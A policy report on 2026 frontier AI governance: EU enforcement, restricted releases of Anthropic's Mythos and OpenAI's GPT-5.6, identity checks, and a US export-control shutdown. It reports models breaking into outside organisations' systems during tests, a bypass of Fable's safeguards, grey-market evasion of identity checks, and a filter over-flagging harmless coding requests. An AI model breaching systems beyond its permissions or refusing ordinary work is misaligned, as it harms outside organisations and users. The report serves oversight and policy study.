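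In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

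Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

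### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during tests. If a model under test is not legally a general-purpose model, Article 55 doesn't apply to it, and the Commission can't enforce the duties to assess its risks and report its break-ins.

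The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading. Under them, a model's lifecycle starts with its first large training run and includes everything the developer later does with it, before or after release. The developer must assess and reduce risks continuously over that lifecycle. On this view, a company that puts a model on the market is also responsible for how it handled the model beforehand. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

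Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model a company was testing. If the model was already on sale, the exemption does not seem to apply, because it covers only activities before a model reaches the market. If the company planned to release the model later, the guidelines and the definition support different conclusions. A research model that the company never meant to sell is the most likely to qualify. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's courts could reject.

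OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the code of practice, which covers risks during development. But the code is a way to show compliance with the Act, and can't extend the Act to models outside the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the companies could break their commitments on testing without facing a fine.

The broad reading makes more sense as safety policy. A model can damage outside computer systems even before its developer starts selling it, and developers often test dangerous abilities with some safeguards removed. But lawmakers had a reason to exempt research, since universities and small companies might avoid useful work if every early experiment had to meet the same duties as a commercial product. An amendment could keep the exemption for ordinary research but cover tests in which a highly capable model might reach outside systems.

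### Paperwork, delay and something to check

The code requires companies to produce a lot of documents. Besides the framework and incident reports, a signatory must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. The report must include test results, random samples of what the model wrote, and plans for the next six months. Critics worry that staff will spend their time describing safety work instead of doing it, and that companies will release models later in Europe than elsewhere.

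Lawmakers have accepted part of the complaint about paperwork. In a 2026 law amending the AI Act, available on EUR-Lex, they recognised that firms that have just outgrown the definition of a small business still struggle with administrative burdens. The code already lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports. The largest developers have a weaker case, since they can afford the staff and already publish much of this material. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but rejected the other two, so its objections to the code do not seem to have been mainly about safety duties.

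Testing could delay a release more than writing the required documents would. The code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests, and a company that has trouble finding outside evaluators might have to advertise for another 20. Done in sequence, these steps would take eight weeks. A company can avoid much of the wait by starting early, and it can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It also doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so it doesn't have to wait in an official queue, as it would under a licensing system.

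Supporters of the code reply that a regulator can't check a company's safety work unless the company has a duty to do it and record it. The autumn inquiries give some evidence for this, because the AI Office could demand more when it found the volunteered documents insufficient. Under the White House accord, nobody could have compelled the companies to answer. Documents written before an incident are especially useful. For example, if a developer's report said that its risks were acceptable only while test models could not reach the internet, a break-out would show at once that the condition had failed.

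Illinois's rules will also give a regulator something to check, because auditors will be able to compare a company's conduct with its own framework. The European rules have the advantage of giving companies less room to choose what they promise. CSET considers the safety and security chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. That is also why complying costs more than in California.

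The argument is strongest for the security of model weights. An official who suspects poor security can ask for the register of copies, the list of people with access and the date of the last review, and each answer will show whether the company did what it promised. The official has less to ask for on incident response. They could find out which executive is responsible, but no specific measure in the code requires a company to rehearse a shutdown.

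## Restricting powerful models to vetted customers

Neither the EU code nor any of the three state laws requires developers to sell only to vetted users, though the code lists this as an example of a safety measure. Anthropic and OpenAI still withheld some of their strongest models from the general public in 2026. Anthropic did so in April on its own initiative. OpenAI had limited specialised models for cybersecurity and biology to selected users, according to the news site Claw Times, before it restricted its new general-purpose model in June because the White House asked it to.

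### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

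Anthropic did not plan to offer this model to the public, because it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

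Anthropic chose the partners itself. On 2 June, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which made its selection test clearer. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model. The two announcements do not list those requirements or explain how Anthropic would monitor what partners did.

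A handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos on the first day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was online. They had apparently not used the model for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

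This leak was less serious than the LLaMA leak of 2023, because the group had no copy of the weights and Anthropic could still cut it off. But the group used the model regularly for two weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring did not detect users who were not on the allowlist. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He also inferred that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak.

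### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

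A developer that takes part can first ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. It also works with the government to select "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

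The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A model could spend a month with the government and several more weeks with partners before anyone else could buy it. The order also selects models only by their hacking abilities, so it could miss one that was dangerous mainly because it helped people make biological weapons. It does not call for developers to have an incident response plan.

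The executive order's section on frontier models ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concludes that developers keep control over when they release a model. Developers face no penalty for staying out of the framework, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that companies outside it may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. WilmerHale adds that voluntary terms may become contract conditions over time, particularly for government suppliers.

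On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The administration has not published it, so a company that wants to become a trusted partner cannot look up the criteria or find out whether it could challenge a rejection.

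### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, before the framework existed. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

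About 20 companies received the model on 26 June. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving customers one at a time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) does not name the companies or state the criteria they had to meet.

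According to OpenAI's announcement, automated classifiers monitor the model's answers for dangerous biology or hacking content as it writes them. If a classifier flags an answer in a high-risk case, the model may pause while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. A flag can also lead to a review of the customer's other conversations.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios and Fortune mention no leak during the preview, but the preview lasted only 13 days.

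### Could OpenAI have refused?

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). When Axios later reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

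The official was right that no law required OpenAI to ask for permission. But earlier that month the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to take both models offline. OpenAI had good reason to fear that a refusal would bring a similar order.

The executive order gave it little protection. The order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, which is narrower than the ban the White House official described to Axios. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

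OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. It said it agreed because a limited preview offered "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected a refusal to delay the launch. A company applying for a licence might reason the same way. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who calls the system informal licensing without consistent rules.

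The administration could reply that an informal request suited an unusual situation, since Congress had passed no law on the subject and OpenAI was free to sell the model widely within two weeks. Those points justify acting quickly, but not keeping the criteria secret. Under a licensing law, OpenAI could at least have read the rules and appealed. The request therefore seems to have been legally voluntary but only partly voluntary in practice.

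### One model in two versions

In June Anthropic began selling the same model in two versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 had cautious safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 lacked them in areas such as cybersecurity and was only for selected partners. Since October organisations have been able to apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, otherwise work in much the same way.

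Most customers probably lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on one test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference matters more to a security team that needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

Life sciences researchers and security teams apply for Mythos through separate programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides the security programme into three tiers.

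| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | 25 |

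Anthropic decides who gets access, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Most of its criteria are public, unlike those for the GPT-5.6 preview. A firm that tests clients' defences can qualify for Red Team Access by showing, for example, that it was recently credited with a discovery in a public catalogue of software flaws. An in-house team must show that its employer has a security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and that the team has the necessary skills, for example through professional certificates.

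Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and human reviewers normally check the alerts from its automated systems. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic.

The best public evidence on misuse concerns earlier versions. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described notable cases that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers without permission. By early December, Mythos 5.2 had been available for less than a month, which is too short to judge whether the new vetting keeps out people who would misuse it.

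### How identity checks work, and how people get around them

To verify an individual, Anthropic asks for a physical passport or other government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie taken with a phone. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

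Vetting shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large grey market that serves developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. Merchants gather accounts in bulk, and resellers sell access to them, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. Each request passes through the reseller's server, so Anthropic sees the reseller's location and account but cannot directly see who wrote the prompt.

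Photo checks make this trade more expensive but don't end it. Some suppliers forge documents and faces with AI, while others pay people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. Those recruits show their real faces and documents, so even a perfect forgery detector would not flag them. If Anthropic bans an account, suppliers can replace it within hours. Qian draws partly on informal conversations, and the size of each part of the market is uncertain.

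Other evidence shows that large-scale evasion is possible. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look suspicious in isolation. Anthropic published this in February, two months before it introduced photo checks, so the case provides little evidence about how well those checks work.

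Criminals can take over an honest customer's account. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic locked some users out in August because malware had hijacked their login sessions. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole an AI access key, the code that lets a company's software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter checks of the customer's identity would not have stopped the criminals.

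Anthropic's security programme covers some of these gaps. Access keys in the Defense tier must expire within seven days, so a thief could not use a single key for three weeks. From 15 December, the tier will ban these keys entirely. Only the Specialized tier requires managed devices with malware protection, which would help against hijacked sessions.

The programme mostly excludes intermediaries. Members may use their access only to secure their own organisation unless Anthropic separately approves each outside service. A consultancy whose staff operate the model and send clients a finished report can apply for approval, but a company that wants to sell an app in which customers write their own prompts cannot get it yet. This is stricter than the identity checks O'Brien and colleagues suggested for such companies.

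### Checks on buyers of computing power

Some proposals use "know your customer" for a different kind of check, on people who rent computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in a paper for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed that cloud companies verify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model and report high-risk customers to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when those customers train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

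Vetting customers controls who can use a model that its developer runs. It doesn't stop a group from training its own model or running stolen weights, but that group may need to rent chips, and a cloud company could notice. Checks on computing power would have missed the chat group that gained access to Mythos Preview, because its members used a model already running on someone else's machines. A government worried about both dangers would need both kinds of check.

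### Time to fix flaws, and records to trace attackers

The strongest argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. By June, the first roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla alone found and patched 271 in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

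Finding a flaw makes people safer only once somebody fixes it, and Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so time was limited. The value of a restricted release therefore depends heavily on how quickly software maintainers can fix flaws. Giving the model to a thousand more organisations might achieve less than paying people to review and install the patches.

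A developer that knows its customers can also trace and remove abusers. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to build and repair its malware and to sort stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Tracing often comes too late to protect the first victims. The same operation had already taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When attackers use stolen keys or resold accounts, tracing may also lead to the wrong customer.

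It is hard to tell how much vetting itself reduces misuse. Anthropic found almost no misuse of Mythos, but it also found almost none of Fable, which anyone can buy. Fable's safeguards may prevent misuse as effectively as the vetting of Mythos customers. Anthropic is also judging its own products, and it is most likely to miss the most skilful attackers.

### Privacy

Monitoring is a particular problem for security work. A bank that asks Mythos to examine its payment system creates a record of the weaknesses it has not yet fixed. If Anthropic stores that record for 30 days, anyone who stole it from Anthropic could learn how to attack the bank. Anthropic exempts some organisations and keeps none of their data, but then it has less evidence if one of their employees misuses the model.

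Anthropic has proposed a technical compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers on infrastructure it controls, where automated checks run on them. This would remove much of the conflict if it works, but the system was not yet generally available when Mythos 5.2 came out.

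Individuals give up a different kind of privacy. Anthropic says it does not copy ID images to its own systems or use them for training, but its staff can view them through Persona, and courts or officials can demand them. Qian also warns that people who sell images of their faces to account suppliers may later find that criminals have used the same images to open fraudulent bank accounts. Stricter checks could increase demand for such images.

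### Small firms, lone researchers and foreigners

A restricted release usually reaches large organisations first, partly because they maintain the most widely used software. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but it had admitted about 200 by then. Everyone else had to wait, including small companies that Lindner thought might struggle most to keep up with AI-assisted attacks.

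The rules have been more open since October. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer them in two days. The price has also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). But an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living cannot apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Two talented researchers who had just left an established consultancy would find these conditions much harder to meet than the consultancy would.

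Access can also depend on nationality. Glasswing included organisations abroad, and Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries. However, it refuses any company that is more than half owned by businesses based in places it does not serve, such as China. A German software firm with a Chinese majority owner therefore cannot get access, even if German hospitals rely on its code. OpenAI complained that the government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the model from those who needed it, including "global partners".

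Vetting is meant to exclude some customers, and the ownership rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries to get access. A better test of fairness is whether excluded defenders can get help another way. The executive order partly addresses this by directing agencies to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. It does not mention hospitals or banks in other countries.

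### Companies and officials as gatekeepers

Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable because a model that finds flaws in code can usually also write good code. Whoever chooses the first customers can therefore favour some businesses over their competitors. Amazon and Google, both launch partners in Glasswing, are also investors in Anthropic. Their investments need not explain their selection, since so much of the world's software runs on their systems that any sensible list would include them. But there were no published criteria that a smaller cloud company could use to argue that it should be included too.

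Anthropic has since published its criteria, which answers much of this objection, but some unequal treatment remains. It is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access but is telling other critical infrastructure operators that most of them need only Defense Access. It can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company.

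Government involvement can reduce favouritism or increase it. Officials know about threats that a company cannot see, and they have less stake in who wins the market for AI services. But they can reward political allies or punish critics, and a company that depends on their goodwill may not dare to complain. Roytburg and Nolan report this worry about the GPT-5.6 release, where the list of approved companies was secret and rejected companies had no way to appeal.

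A law could reduce the risk by requiring published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and an appeal to an independent body. This process would take longer than an informal request, which could be a serious drawback if a dangerous model were days from release. To act faster, lawmakers could allow a temporary restriction that expires after, say, 30 days unless officials justify it under the published criteria. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted well under 30 days.

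## The June 2026 US order to cut off foreign users of Claude

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under threat of criminal penalties, to deny foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after private negotiations. Two weeks after the order was issued, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not require it to.

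### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

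At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That evening Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

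On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), with twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

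The Commerce Department first eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter from Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

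On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on readmitting its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. By then the law no longer required a licence for any of them.

### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Besides shipments abroad, its *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) counts releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats the designs as exported to India. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains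 that the rule does not apply to colleagues who are US citizens, permanent residents or members of certain protected groups.

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (2025). The rule lets the bureau inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The bureau reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so applying for a licence was unlikely to restore access to the models quickly.

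Lutnick also relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

The department needed neither a new law nor public consultation. Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that procedure, as the statute in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* shows. Congress also exempted them from the provisions companies usually use to ask courts to review an agency's decision, which leaves companies with harder arguments, such as that the agency exceeded its powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that an "is informed" letter does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

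"Is informed" letters are fairly routine in the chip trade, where they usually concern sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The regulation lists countries of concern, yet the order applied equally to a Canadian hospital. The department could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, and that a Russian agency might well use an account in Canada. That would justify watching for suspicious accounts everywhere, but it only weakly justifies excluding every foreigner.

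### Is a chat with Claude an export?

Whether the order was lawful depends on what Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, particular answers it gives, and any use of it.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

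Some answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could therefore count. This would justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter did not identify any controlled items that the models would help people make or use.

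The order covered any use of Claude, which makes it the hardest kind of order to defend legally. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

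The department might argue that access can amount to a transfer because foreign rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software programs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from them. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make access a controlled release.

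Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The department's case looks reasonable when applied to staff who handle model weights, but weak when applied to the public. That weakness made little difference, because a company that had 90 minutes to comply and was threatened with prosecution could not wait for a judge to rule.

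### Why a ban on foreigners stopped Americans too

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It had introduced photo ID checks for some users in April, but those checks confirm a person's identity without establishing whether export law treats that person as foreign. The letter also covered exports to any destination abroad. On the department's theory, Anthropic therefore needed to know that each user was not a "foreign person" and was in the United States, a requirement that would have excluded even Americans on holiday abroad.

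None of the records that an AI company might hold would have answered both questions.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Approximate location, unless the user disguises it | Nationality |
| US driving licence | Identity | Usually citizenship, since states also license foreign residents |
| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | Whether the holder is also a US citizen or permanent resident |
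| US passport or permanent resident card | That the holder is not a foreign person | Where the holder is now |
| Employer's staff list | Each employee's status, if the employer has checked it | Who is actually using the account |

Business customers made the problem harder, because a company that builds an app on Claude may have thousands of users whom Anthropic has never dealt with. Proof of permission to work in the United States would not help either, because many foreigners have work visas.

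With the right records, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running at some American companies. Only a small number of partners had it, and each could have supplied a list of employees who were citizens or permanent residents and whose accounts worked only from its US offices. Fable 5 had far too many users for that. At best, Anthropic could have shut everyone out and readmitted people as they proved their status, which would have meant collecting citizenship documents from a large part of the public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such controls.

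Such records would be sensitive and would provide little protection. An American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can, and a foreign intelligence service could pay an American to open an account.

In its letter of 26 June, the department dropped the nationality test for the organisations it approved, so their foreign employees could also use Mythos. This in effect replaced a ban on foreigners with an allowlist of organisations. Anthropic could enforce the new rule because it already knew who those organisations were.

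### What each side gave as its reason

According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Sacks publicly described the bypass as serious enough to make the model usable as a cyber weapon, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told the House hearing that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

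Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. By 30 June, Anthropic had tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

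If those results are right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable and leave its competitors on sale. But the evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, and the department did not publish its own evaluation with the order. Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about how seriously the company took the first warning. The House members asked whether Lutnick's officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the formal order.

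Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Evidence against retaliation included Sacks's statement that he hoped Fable would return as soon as possible, and the administration's request to OpenAI for restrictions two weeks later. The public evidence does not settle the motive, and published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

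### What Anthropic agreed to

In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms are not public, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether Anthropic had broken them.

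Anthropic announced that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised selected agencies earlier access to those models and their safeguards so that they could test both before release. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

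The company also began to fill in parts of an incident response plan. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic would start putting preliminary fixes in place for the most severe class of bypass as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A new team would watch the main channels for reports around the clock.

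The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first question of this scale, because other models could do the same things. If both sides had accepted such a scale before June, they could have argued about a score instead of about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously. But the draft did not specify which score would justify taking a model off the market.

### Costs to customers and allies

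Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn model to "hundreds of millions of people". Most could switch to an older Claude model, a fallback of the kind O'Brien and colleagues had recommended. Switching was harder for companies that had built products around Fable. Legion LegalTech, a California start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion had every reason to stress its losses because it was seeking an injunction, but its problem was real. Its Canadian staff would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

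The shutdown also exposed a gap in contracts. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that suppliers typically give credits for short outages and customers may be able to terminate after very long ones, but the 18-day shutdown fell between the two. The firm recommends contract terms that provide for notice, lower fees and help moving to another model when a government forces a withdrawal. Some problems continued after the models returned. Anthropic acknowledged that its new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

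Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could find them. The 26 June list restored access to Mythos only for US organisations, so Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait.

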